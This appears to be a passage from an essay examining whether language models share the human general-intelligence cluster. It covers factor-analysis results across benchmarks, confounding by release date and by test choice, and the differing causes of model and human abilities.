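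Most later studies also found one dominant factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, though across only 19 models and five benchmarks. In people, *g* accounts for a much smaller share.

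The correlations also depend heavily on which models are included. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Release date can have the same effect as age, and Epoch AI, a research group, warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. Suppose models of the same generation showed no correlation between two tests, but the differences between generations had three times the variance of the differences within them. The correlation across all the models would then be 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, about what Ilić and Gignac found.

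The results also depend on the choice of tests, because an analysis can find only the abilities that its tests measure. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict between Burnell's three factors and Ilić and Gignac's one partly to this, and suggests that AI may need different tests from people, as children need different ones from adults. Popular benchmarks mostly ask written questions that a model answers in one session, so they would show a strong general factor even if no model could remember anything from one session to the next.

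### The human cluster or another one?

A general factor in machines is therefore weak evidence that they share the human cluster, and their ability profiles are evidence against it. If a job applicant can do calculus, an employer can safely expect the applicant to remember on Tuesday what a colleague explained on Monday. That inference failed for GPT-5, which had full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, because its abilities have different causes. Children learn to count, talk and remember with one developing brain, long before they learn calculus. Developers trained GPT-5 on huge amounts of text and then stopped changing it, so it could know a great deal without learning anything lasting from its users.

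Language models do seem to have a cluster of their own. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 within a category. A model's score on science questions is therefore a decent guide to its programming ability. This is apparently because developers improve all these skills together by training larger models on more data, so the cluster should hold wherever developers train models in a similar way.

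The human cluster of abilities may not hold elsewhere. When Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removed the general factor, the largest remaining pattern separated Anthropic's models from the rest. They were relatively good at carrying out long tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. A company's choices can thus separate abilities that usually go together, somewhat as a hospital could change its routine so that patients in blue gowns no longer ate lunch at noon. The human cluster also depends on institutions, since schools teach reading and arithmetic to the same children, but schools do not decide whether their pupils have long-term memory, as a company can for its models.

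Developers are working on lasting memory, and a future model may have all ten abilities on the list. Its abilities would still go together for different reasons from a person's, so whether it belonged to the same kind would depend on what sort of kind general intelligence is. If general intelligence is like "tiger", the machine's different origin would exclude it, as a different origin excluded Kripke's reptile. If general intelligence is like "predator", only what the machine can do would matter. An employer deciding what work to give the machine could use the second sense, but a psychologist predicting which abilities would fail together would need the first, because a stroke and a software fault do different damage.
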